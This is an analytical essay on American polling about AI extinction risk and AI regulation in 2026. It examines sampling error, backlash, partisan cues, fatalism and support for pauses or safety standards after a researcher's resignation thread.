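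Publication dates can also mislead. Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 3,488 Americans between 22 and 28 June, before the September resignation, and 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, a familiar finding. It published the report on 16 September, the same day as the Politico poll, so readers could easily have taken both as reactions to Coxon.

### Questions with an earlier reading

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos had been asking since March whether AI was having a positive or negative impact on society. In a poll that ended on 20 September, 39% said negative, up from 36% in August. This was the highest figure so far, and Reuters made it the headline. Only 11% said positive, and the other half of the sample were unsure or didn't answer.

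We can check whether a 3-point rise could be chance by using the standard error of a percentage, which measures how far it typically falls from the truth because of random sampling. The standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n is the number of people interviewed. Ipsos interviewed 1,277 adults in September, and we assume it interviewed the same number in August.

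- For September, 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277 gives 0.000186, and the square root is 0.0137, or about 1.4 points.
- For August, 0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277 gives 0.000180, and the square root is 0.0134, or about 1.3 points.
- For the difference between them, 0.000186 + 0.000180 gives 0.000366, and the square root is 0.0191, or about 1.9 points.

Multiplying 1.9 by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, which is about 3.8 points. The rise of 3 is smaller than that. If opinion had not changed at all, two polls of this size would still differ by 3 points or more about 12% of the time. (Reuters gives a margin of 3 points for the September poll, slightly wider than the simple formula implies. Using that figure for both polls, the margin on the difference becomes 4.2.)

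By the same calculation, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 1-point fall to a 7-point rise, and a 7-point rise in a month would be remarkable. Ipsos would have needed about 2,000 people in each poll to reduce the margin of error on the change to 3 points, and about 4,000 in each for an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point rise.

"Highest level since March" is weaker evidence of a change in opinion than it seems. If Ipsos asked the question every month, September was its seventh reading, and even if opinion had not changed, the latest of seven readings would be the highest about one time in seven by chance.

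Even if the rise was real, the thread alone is unlikely to have caused it. Three per cent of American adults is about 8 million people. If the thread was as persuasive as the op-eds that Coppock and colleagues tested, it would have persuaded 20 in every 100 readers on the day, and 10 of them would still have been persuaded ten days later. To produce the rise, about 80 million American adults would have had to read the thread, not just its first post. By contrast, 69% of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll, equivalent to roughly 185 million adults, said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Even if some of them had only seen a headline, news coverage reached far more people than the thread could have.

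Quinnipiac's older question, about AI in people's day-to-day lives, shows no rise in expected harm. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm, compared with 55% and 34% in March, when Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults. If the September sample was about as large, the margin of error on the change is 3.7 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of 6 points and a rise of 2. This is firmer evidence than the Reuters/Ipsos poll provides, although the question is slightly different. Expectations about AI in daily life did not get much worse between March and September, though they may have improved over the summer and then worsened again.

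The most relevant repeated poll question is YouGov's tracker on AI and human extinction. In the headline comparison YouGov published in September, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Even if each survey included only 300 liberals, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points, so the 19-point rise is too large to be explained by sampling error.

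It is much less clear when the 19-point rise among liberals happened. The comparison begins in 2023, and the national figure had already recovered from 36% in late 2024 to 45% in April 2026, before Coxon was known outside the industry. Liberals may have accounted for a good part of that recovery. If about one adult in four is liberal, their rise would add about 5 points to the national figure, and those points could have accumulated at any time over the three years.

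YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a poll for The Economist taken between 18 and 21 September, found that the share who considered AI's risks very serious ranged from 29% to 53% depending on party. The average across three groups of about equal size is roughly 42%. "Rising quickly" is the strongest language from any pollster that had its own earlier results to compare, and should be treated as some evidence of an increase. But it refers to concern about AI's risks in general, so it doesn't show that people had become more worried about extinction.

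| Poll | When and how many | What people judged | Result | Earlier reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate | None known |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | AI's impact on society | 39% negative | 36% in August |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too quick | None known |
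| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Future AI threatening human survival | 73% concerned | None known |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | AI in day-to-day life | 53% more harm than good | 55% in March |
| YouGov | September | AI ending the human race | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned | 42% and 45% in 2023 |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction from AI | 33% high | None known |

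### New worry or old worry

These results could mean that the warnings made many people much more worried about extinction, but the general questions didn't capture the change. This is quite possible, since Pew's general figure and YouGov's extinction figure have diverged before.

General questions may be particularly bad at detecting new fear among people who already dislike AI. A teacher might have told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good because students were cheating with it. If the teacher then read about Coxon in September and became afraid of extinction, the answer to Quinnipiac would be the same. If 10% of adults became newly afraid of extinction, and 7 in 10 of them had already expected more harm than good, the other 3 in 10 would add at most 3 points to Quinnipiac's figure, which the poll could not distinguish from chance.

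However, only one extinction question is known to have been asked before September 2026, and its earlier result is from 2023. A sudden jump would be much easier to believe if the same question had produced a much lower figure in August 2026.

Lambert instead argues that Coxon's complaint spread because the public was already primed. People had been "striking matches for years about AI risk", Lambert writes, but with little effect until the Hugging Face hack and the mathematical breakthroughs made the public receptive. Coxon happened to be the next person to speak out. This would explain why Jan Leike's similar complaint in 2024 spread so much less.

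In polls taken before September, many people were already worried about AI. In late May and early June, 27% of voters in Jain's poll thought that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In April, YouGov (2026) asked Americans to pick any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% picked "cautious" and 47% "concerned". Young people had grown particularly pessimistic about work. According to Gallup (2026), the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year.

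Lambert was writing on 10 September, before any of the American polls, and was mainly explaining why the thread spread, which is not quite the same as explaining whether it persuaded people. If people shared the thread because they already had the fears it described, it may have changed few minds, and opinion would look much the same before and after. But if the summer's events had only made people willing to listen, the thread could have changed many minds. Lambert's metaphor of a match dropped on dry ground fits the second case better, because the match does start the fire.

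The last interpretation is that pollsters wrote new questions in September, which picked up worry that had been there for years. This accounts for the largest numbers rather well. The best evidence is a YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults from December 2025, before either 2026 essay appeared. It found 75% concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, 29% of them very concerned. Quinnipiac used similar wording, and its American figure, which made headlines nine months later, was 2 points lower.

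The British result shows that a large majority will express concern in answer to this type of question without any prompting from Coxon, although the two polls covered different countries and the pollsters recruit people differently. Quinnipiac's "very concerned" share of 38% is 9 points above the British 29%, which might reflect a real increase in the intensity of concern or just the differences between the two polls.

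Worry about AI can look much smaller under a different question wording. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries for the three most likely causes of human extinction, only 9% to 16% included robots or AI. A pollster who asked that question in September 2026 could have reported that few people fear an AI apocalypse, even if the share had doubled.

A pollster could easily measure the effect of wording by randomly giving half of a sample Quinnipiac's survival question and the other half YouGov's question about the end of the human race, on the same day. If 73% of the first half and 45% of the second were concerned, wording would explain the whole 28-point gap between Quinnipiac's September figure and YouGov's April one. If the figures were 73% and 65%, most of the gap would have to come from a change in opinion since April, or from the difference between phone and online polls.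 No pollster seems to have run this test.

Most of the 63% and the 73% probably reflects worry that people already had, because they gave similar answers to similar questions before September. Concern probably also rose somewhat, since YouGov reports increases in both countries and the Reuters/Ipsos figure moved in the same direction. The size of the increase is unknown, but a rise of more than a few points in general negativity about AI looks unlikely because Quinnipiac's result was flat.

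### October to December

An effect would matter more if it lasted until people voted than if it faded within a week. Pollsters could check how long any effect lasted by repeating the September questions. By early December, none appears to have published new results for the Politico question or Quinnipiac's survival question, and YouGov doesn't appear to have published later results from its American tracker.

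The closest thing to a follow-up is the poll that Ipsos ran for ABC News and The Washington Post between 9 and 13 October, about a month after the thread. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (Guskin, 2026) reports that 33% of Americans said there was a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. That is 4 points below the 37% in the Politico poll who thought the risk was significant or almost certain, but the gap may not mean that the panic was fading. Ipsos offered different answers, recruited its panel at random and asked about extinction in a list with other dangers, and any of these could produce a difference of that size.

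Of the dangers on the list, AI hacking secure computer systems came top, with 73% calling it a high risk, followed by the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%) and greater economic inequality (54%). Extinction came last. The order matches Trippenbach and colleagues' research on messages, in which jobs did much better than extinction. People had also just seen hacking happen, so their worry about it may owe more to the summer's incidents than to anything Coxon wrote, although the thread did warn that AI would soon be able to hack anything.

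In the same poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, while 49% said it was bad for them personally and 50% said it was good. That gap might explain why answers to Quinnipiac's question about day-to-day life did not change after a month of extinction headlines. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), which was put to Americans on 5 November, also asked about society in general, so it could not show whether worry about extinction had lasted.

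The October poll may also have come too late to catch a temporary effect. If concern on YouGov's tracker had jumped from 45% in April to 55% in the week of the thread, it would have been the largest rise in the series. But if that increase had then faded as fast as the effect of the op-eds, concern would have fallen to 50% by late September, and the remaining 5-point rise would have been about the smallest the tracker can detect.

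The next reading of that question will therefore be more informative than all the new questions from September combined. If concern is well above 50%, American opinion changed lastingly after April, though the change couldn't be attributed to the thread alone, since Amodei's essay, the hack and other events came in the same months. If concern is back around 45%, either the alarm faded or it never rose much above its spring level, and the September polls can't show which.

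## Backlash, party division and fatalism

Even if YouGov's next poll shows that more Americans worry about extinction, the national figure can hide ways in which the warnings went wrong. Some readers may have become less worried, one party's supporters may have become worried while the other's did not, and some people may have become more afraid but decided that nothing can be done. Backlash, party division and fatalism are different outcomes, and evidence for one is usually not evidence for the others.

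### Pushing people the wrong way

Backlash occurs when a message moves opinion away from the position it argues for. The usual explanation is reactance, a theory that the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966. People like to feel free to make up their own minds, and if a message seems to threaten that freedom, they may reassert it by doing the opposite. Someone who resents Shumer's advice to practise with AI for an hour a day, for example, might refuse to use it. Coxon gives most readers no instructions, so his thread should cause less reactance, although people who like their chatbots might resent talk of a ban on improving them.

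Researchers noticed such reactions before they had a theory for them. In a 1944 study of voters, Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet mentioned "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they read or heard. Many later came to think boomerangs were common, partly because of a 1979 experiment in which students read mixed evidence on the death penalty and said they had become more certain of what they already believed.

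Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, worked out what it would take to detect backlash. Backlash occurs when a warning leaves a person less worried than they would have been without it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the warning, so researchers compare the averages of randomly assigned groups. If average worry falls, the warning must have made at least some people less worried, but a few may have become less worried even if the average rises. For example, if 30 of 100 readers become more worried and 10 become less worried by the same amount, the average changes as much as if 20 had become more worried and nobody had become less worried.

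Guess and Coppock therefore looked separately at people who already disagreed with the message, because most theories predict that they are the most likely to react against it. In one of their three experiments, 2,122 Americans saw graphs about gun laws less than three weeks after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Most opinions hardly moved, but evidence against gun control reduced support for stricter laws by about 7 points among people who had favoured them. In another, 1,170 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Opponents of a higher wage who saw two videos in favour of it ended up 0.77 points more favourable, on a seven-point scale, than opponents who saw one video from each side.

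The remaining experiment, with 683 people, updated the 1979 study of the death penalty. Some participants read two reports finding that executions reduce crime, and others read two finding that they increase it. The gap in belief between these groups was about one point on a seven-point scale, and it was about the same size among supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Across all three experiments, 23 of the 24 main effects ran in the direction of the information, and the exception was too small to distinguish from zero. (*Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight corrections to the published version, none of which changes this conclusion.)

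Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reached a similar result with factual corrections. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* re-examined a 2010 study in which conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it did. Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and could not reproduce the effect.

Most people may not care deeply about the minimum wage, so Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, asked people which political issue mattered most to them and had an AI model write arguments against their position on it. Short, neutral arguments did not harden participants' views, and paragraph-long arguments in the first person softened them somewhat. Views hardened only when the AI attacked participants' positions harshly and with contempt.

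This is encouraging for writers of alarmed first-person essays, because both 2026 texts are in the first person and neither insults its readers. Coxon accuses two companies, not the reader, of gambling with lives. The arguments that followed on X were often less polite, and Velez and Liu's results suggest that a reader who met the warning through a sneering reply to their own post would be more likely to harden their existing view than one who read the thread. There may be exceptions, such as the gloomy climate message that seemed to lower policy support among doubters.

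### Critics and distrusted messengers

Eleven days after Shumer put his essay online, Fortune ran a fierce response by Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who both work with the pro-technology Abundance Institute. They agree that AI can do long, complex tasks at record speed but call the rest of the essay irresponsible. They object most to its opening comparison with Covid, which they think was bound to frighten people. They want governments to protect a "right to compute".

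Chilson and Frazier's article criticizes the author, but it would be evidence of backlash only if the essay had made them less worried about AI, and nothing in the article suggests that it did. If anything, their complaint assumes that such essays work as intended. They write that many people fear AI and that legislators feel pressure to clamp down on it as a result. Even a hundred hostile articles would be weak evidence of backlash, because most of their writers probably held the same views in January.

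Distrust of the messenger normally weakens a message, bringing its effect closer to zero. Backlash would require the message to move attitudes in the direction opposite to the one intended. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% had not much, and only 3% had a lot.

In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders, at least 47% of the sample must have been both distrustful and concerned. The two attitudes are compatible. About half of respondents in Politico's poll thought the leaders' warnings were sincere, and a person can believe that Dario Amodei is frightened without trusting him to put safety before revenue. Coxon takes roughly this position, so distrust of the leaders may have made his resignation more convincing.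 However, Quinnipiac asked about people who run the companies, and the public may feel differently about an employee who has just left one.

### Liberals moved and conservatives did not

YouGov's tracker shows no evidence of backlash among conservatives, which would appear as a fall in their concern about AI ending the human race. The share who were concerned was 45% in 2023 and 44% in September 2026, a difference well within the margin of error. Over the same period, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, so the groups diverged because liberals became more worried.

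A flat trend could still combine two opposing effects. If three years of warnings had raised conservatives' concern by 6 points and hostile politicians had lowered it by 7, the tracker would show the same result.

If the warnings were responsible, it is odd that liberals and conservatives diverged. Velez and Liu cite a 2023 book by Alexander Coppock, which found that people with very different starting points tend to move in the same direction, by about the same amount, when they see the same information. Political scientists call this parallel updating, and Georgarakis (2021), in *Updating in Parallel under Threat*, proposes that people also react this way to threats such as pandemics and terrorist attacks. In the op-ed experiment, Democrats moved about two thirds as far as Republicans, a much smaller difference than one group moving 19 points and the other not moving. So liberals and conservatives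 probably did not see the same information. They follow different media and different leaders, and either could explain the gap.

| What people said | When | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, by ideology) | 2023 | 42% | 45% |
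| AI is moving too fast (YouGov) | 9–11 May 2026 | 77% | 68% |
| AI is moving too quickly (YouGov) | 29 May–1 June 2026 | 71% | 66% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico, by 2024 vote) | 13–15 September 2026 | 70% | 60% |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 18–21 September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September 2026 | About 75% | About 50% |
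| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, by ideology) | September 2026 | 61% | 44% |

Republicans and Democrats were only 1 point apart in their concern about AI in June 2025, but they had been moving in opposite directions. Republican concern had fallen 9 points since 2023, while Democratic concern had risen from 31% in 2021. The June 2025 survey, reported in Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), is the usual evidence for the belief, widespread until recently, that worry about AI is not a party matter.

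In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking ran a better-designed test of the same idea, which Travis M. describes in *Study Report*. The survey asked 403 Americans how worried they were about 16 possible problems with AI, from deepfakes to superintelligence, and averaged each person's answers. How conservative or progressive people were did not predict their average worry. The only differences on individual problems were that conservatives worried slightly less about AI increasing inequality and about AI discriminating against people. The report concludes that concern about AI has not yet been politicized.

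The sample may have been too small to settle whether liberals and conservatives were already divided over extinction in October 2025. The gap YouGov found between them in September 2026 is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.15 between ideology and concern, which was also the study's cutoff for treating a correlation on a single problem as negligible. Some division could therefore have gone undetected, but the result makes a large one unlikely.

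By spring 2026, Republicans and Democrats were clearly divided over AI. In a Fox News poll, 53% of Republicans viewed it favourably, while 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. Coxon had not yet written his thread, so it can't have caused that split.

Republicans' views on the speed of AI development look less stable than their views on extinction. In two YouGov polls in May, 68% and then 66% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, a few points below Democrats (YouGov, 2026; YouGov, 2026). In late September, an AP-NORC poll found about half of Republicans saying so, against about three quarters of Democrats, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). If the Republican share really fell by 15 points over the summer, that would be the strongest sign so far of people moving away from the warnings. Some of the fall may come from the method, since AP-NORC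 recruits people at random and YouGov uses volunteers. But Democrats gave about the same answer to both pollsters, so the method could explain the fall only if it affected Republicans much more than Democrats.

Speed was also the question on which politicians had just taken sides. Amodei had called for a slower pace, and President Trump opposed one.

### How leaders set their followers' opinions

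An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other leader that tells followers which position is theirs. Most voters have no time to study whether a superintelligent AI could escape human control, so they look at who believes it. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes this shortcut as a way to make decisions easier, particularly on subjects where scientists know far more than voters. Voters may think the danger is probably real if their own party's leader says so, but suspect the other party's leader of using it to justify something that leader already wanted.

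That second inference may have done a lot to shape American opinion on climate change. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republicans became sceptical of climate science largely in reaction to Democratic politicians who championed it. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into measures of scepticism reaching back to 1986, and used software to track what party leaders said about the climate in the news. Scepticism rose after Democrats spoke up more. Big Think explains that this order was consistent, and that changes in public opinion did not predict what politicians said next. This counts against the possibility that Democrats were only responding to Republican doubts.

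Something else could still have driven both trends, so Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with about 3,000 Americans. Participants read a statement on the scientific consensus along with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat, and the cues made some of them more sceptical. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, concludes that leaders have "tremendous power to repel the followers of their opponents".

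Merkley and Stecula call this a backlash. Their finding is compatible with Guess and Coppock's, because people who rarely turn against a position in response to an argument for it may still do so when their political opponents adopt it. Guess and Coppock say their results do not cover party cues.

Party leaders don't control every belief. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news most were especially likely to doubt climate change, but that this made no difference to their doubts about evolution. Extinction by AI is probably closer to climate change, since few people grew up with a view on it. A leader's opposition also doesn't necessarily stop an argument from persuading people. Velez and Liu cite a 2023 experiment by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand in which a message persuaded people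 nearly as much even when they learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, opposed it.

In September, Trump gave a fairly clear cue that he dismissed fears about AI. When reporters asked him on 11 September whether he worried about extinction, he said he did not and that his concern was losing to other countries, according to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an unsigned essay from SmarterArticles. Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that would not happen, and soon afterwards he was calling the fears a hoax.

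Trump's voters often disagreed with him on AI. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found in May that only 13% of them wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating it, although Trump was pushing to deregulate. In September, while Trump was dismissing the risk, 60% of them still saw at least a moderate chance that AI would destroy humanity, and Landymore notes that they were as likely as Kamala Harris's voters to be almost certain of it. But the pollster interviewed them within days of his first remarks, so most had had little time to hear them. The polls with wide party gaps came afterwards but used different questions, and no pollster seems to have asked Republicans the same question just before and just after the remarks.

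Trump may also have influenced people who dislike him. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of his performance on AI. Some liberals may have grown worried about AI because he told them not to, much as Republicans may have grown doubtful about climate change because Al Gore cared about it. This would help explain why worry rose only among liberals, though much of the rise could have come before Trump mentioned a hoax.

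Other cues were mixed. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, both on the left, had a bill against superintelligence ready before Coxon resigned, and Merkley and Stecula's theory predicts that the two politicians' support would put off some Republicans. But Elon Musk, who spent heavily to get Trump elected in 2024, endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue so far. Fox News found voters closely divided over which party would handle AI better, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that voters in a March NBC News poll trusted neither.

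### Afraid and resigned

Fatalism is the belief that nothing one does will change the outcome. A person can think a risk is large without being fatalistic, because a large risk can be preventable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, thinks that extinction is close to certain on the current path and has spent years campaigning to change that path. People often infer fatalism from how worried someone sounds. Landymore calls the 17% who are almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity "quite fatalistic", although Politico's question was about the size of the risk, not whether it could be prevented.

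Two people the Associated Press interviewed for its September poll show the difference. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, expects driverless lorries to run on the interstate day and night. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," Theusch said. "It's going to evolve." Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, is also unhappy about AI, but she blames the president for refusing to regulate it. Theusch sounds resigned, while Stewart objects to a decision that could be changed.

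A survey could separate people like Theusch from people like Stewart by asking whether anything could change the course of AI, and then whether anything the respondent did would help. Most well-known polls instead measure trust in the government to manage AI. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lack faith in the government's ability to regulate AI, about the same as in 2023. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 47% of adults had little or no trust in the US to regulate AI effectively and 44% had at least some.

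These answers measure doubt about whether a remedy would work, which Witte calls low response efficacy. They aren't quite fatalism, because a voter may think this government is hopeless but the next one will be fine, while a fatalist would have the same doubts whoever was president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, as one would expect with a Republican in the White House.

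The Fox figure has held steady, which also counts against the idea that successive warnings have weakened people's faith in a solution. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Some of them may think this is important but hopeless, but if most of the public had given up, fewer people would probably want the government to take on the job.

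### Three hundred people in London

The evidence on behaviour is less encouraging. On 28 February 2026, between Shumer's essay and Coxon's thread, about 300 people marched through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, one of the organisers, called it the largest protest specifically about AI safety. Even if all the marchers were Londoners, they made up about 1 in 30,000 of the city's population.

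SmarterArticles compares this with an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo, in which 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles argues that people who hold a belief as a conviction organize around it through campaign groups with paid staff, lawsuits and party platforms. Since the public has done little of this, SmarterArticles doubts that most people believe in the danger in a way that affects what they do.

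The march took place six months before Coxon resigned, so it can't show how people responded to him. The essay also cites the absence of AI from the 16 worries in Gallup's March survey, but Gallup chose the list, so respondents couldn't pick AI. Gallup's separate question asking people to name the country's most important problem in their own words would be a fairer test.

Jain's poll did give people the chance to name AI, and a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but ranked other issues higher, which is much better evidence of a gap between fear and priorities. But people can rank AI low without being resigned to it. A woman with a sick child and a rent increase can believe that AI may kill everyone, hope that someone prevents it, and vote based on health care.

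People worry more about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, which helps explain its low salience. In Clearer Thinking's survey, 55% were highly concerned about what AI would do to society, but only 35% about what it would do to their own lives. Of all respondents, 43% worried more for society than for themselves, and 2.4% worried more for themselves. In the discussion of Jain's results, the pollsters argued that AI will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects. Their evidence is that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. They compare AI with abortion, where polls gave little indication of how much the issue would hurt Republicans in elections until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade.

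A simpler reply to the essay is that organisations usually come before mass action. The nuclear freeze campaign gave worried Americans local groups to join, whereas Coxon's readers had to look for a meeting to attend. Anyone who wanted to vote on AI would have struggled to choose, since neither party had a clear advantage on the issue. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said that every protest it holds "is bigger than the last". This growth is from a tiny base, but any growth would be unlikely if the public were resigned.

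An experiment could help to tell resignation apart from a lack of opportunity. Researchers would invite a random half of several thousand people who say they are very worried about AI to a local meeting with a named organiser, then count how many in each half attend or contact a politician over the next few months. A large difference between the halves would mean that most of the inaction came from not being asked, while hardly any difference would make resignation or indifference the better explanation.

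The fight over data centres is an informal version of this test. Residents who oppose one can attend a planning meeting, join neighbours who are already campaigning, and possibly stop construction. Data centres became a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections. The risk of extinction did not draw crowds, although many more people say they fear it than will ever live beside a data centre.

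## Support for specific policies

People who fear extinction from AI have to choose among many policies, from safety tests to a permanent ban, whereas people who oppose a data centre want to stop it from being built. A warning can raise support for a policy only if many people don't yet support it.

### How much room was left

The same persuasive effect raises support less when a measure is already popular. If a text persuades one in five of the people who don't yet support a measure, support that starts at 30% rises to 44%, which a competent pollster would detect. Support that starts at 86% rises to about 89%, which pollsters could easily miss with two polls of 1,000 people.

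Most AI measures were already popular before either 2026 essay appeared. In YouGov's first poll of April 2023, 69% of Americans backed a six-month pause after reading in the question that technology leaders were calling for one. The same month, the Existential Risk Observatory found 24% support for a pause before its participants saw any warning. The two surveys used different samples and answer options, but the 45-point gap shows that a single figure for "support for a pause" means little.

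Later polls found that large majorities favoured caution. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a poll for a progressive campaign group, 76% of adults said companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and 12% disagreed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the open letter, found that just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. All three polls predate Shumer's essay.

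Demand for regulation was still growing slowly. Quinnipiac University found that the share who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. In the closest poll before Coxon's thread, from August 2026, 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation (Rutgers, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 2026).

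The highest earlier figures are in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. In it, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Both were agree-or-disagree questions, which tend to inflate support because some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. Another item, which 84% accepted, said both that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, so respondents who accepted only one claim could not say so. Even if these figures are 15 points too high, Coxon could not have added much to them.

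### The September answers, from mild to severe

After Coxon's thread, pollsters asked about policies of very different severity. The table lists the mildest first, each beside the most similar earlier poll question. It leaves out CBS News, which reported only in general terms that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

| What people endorsed in September 2026 | Share | Most similar earlier question |
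|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for AI are important (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 91% | Safety standards rather than no regulation: 78% (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 86% | Companies must prove safety before release: 76% (Demand Progress, October 2025) |
| Keeping AI under human control is a highly important task for government (AP-NORC) | About 80% | Build smarter-than-human AI only when companies can control it: 82% (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) |
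| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 64% | AI is advancing too quickly: 63% (Pew, February 2026) |
| Slowing AI development would be good (Reuters/Ipsos) | 55% | Slow down rather than speed up: 47% (Verasight, January 2024) |
| AI companies should slow down (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 47% | None known |
| Pause rather than carry on (Politico) | 48% | Immediate pause until AI is proven safe: just under two thirds (Future of Life Institute, October 2025) |
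| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 30% | Temporary ban rather than standards: 21% (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) |

Support falls steadily as the measures get harsher, so alarm still had room to raise support for the harsher ones. But only one row compares answers to nearly the same question at two different times. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% thought so in the week after Shumer's essay peaked. Labow reports 64% for AP-NORC in late September. Coxon's thread and a summer of AI break-ins came between the two polls. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. AP-NORC's answers add up to almost 100% without a "not sure" group, so some people who would have told Pew they weren't sure probably picked a side. AP-NORC's figure might have been lower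 than 64% if it had offered Pew's options, so there is no sign that more people came to think AI was moving too fast.

The figures in the right-hand column drop from two thirds to 48% after 2025, but they are not safe evidence that support for a pause either fell or rose. The Future of Life Institute asked about a pause "until safety is proven", which makes the pause sound like a precaution with a natural end.

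Quinnipiac's 30% figure for a halt probably understates how many people would accept one. The poll offered four options on the pace of development and asked which came closest to each person's view, so someone content with either a slowdown or a stop had to choose one. In total, 77% wanted at least a slowdown. Support for a halt also depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

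If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of voters chose the ban in the first but not in the second. They seem to want someone in charge of the technology and to see a ban as a crude way to get that. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative changed from data centres with no AI rules to data centres with guardrails.

The wording somewhat favored the standards option. It promised to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI from evading human control, while the no-regulation option only made users responsible for illegal activity. Across eight ways of asking about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%. The lowest figure was for national-security testing of the most capable models, which 23% opposed. A warning that moved opinion by 5 points would therefore change the published figure less than a pollster's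 choice among these eight wordings would.

Before answering an earlier Verasight poll, *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024), respondents read that faster development could make lives better and economies richer, and that slower development could reduce safety risks. Of those polled, 47% sided with slowing down, 24% with speeding up, and 29% with neither. In September 2026, Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. About a third took neither position, much as in 2024.

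### Naming the price

People readily accept some policies that have drawbacks. Only 9% opposed independent standards in a Quinnipiac poll, even though the question mentioned that the standards might slow AI development. Many people don't see slower development as a drawback, since about two thirds think AI is moving too fast.

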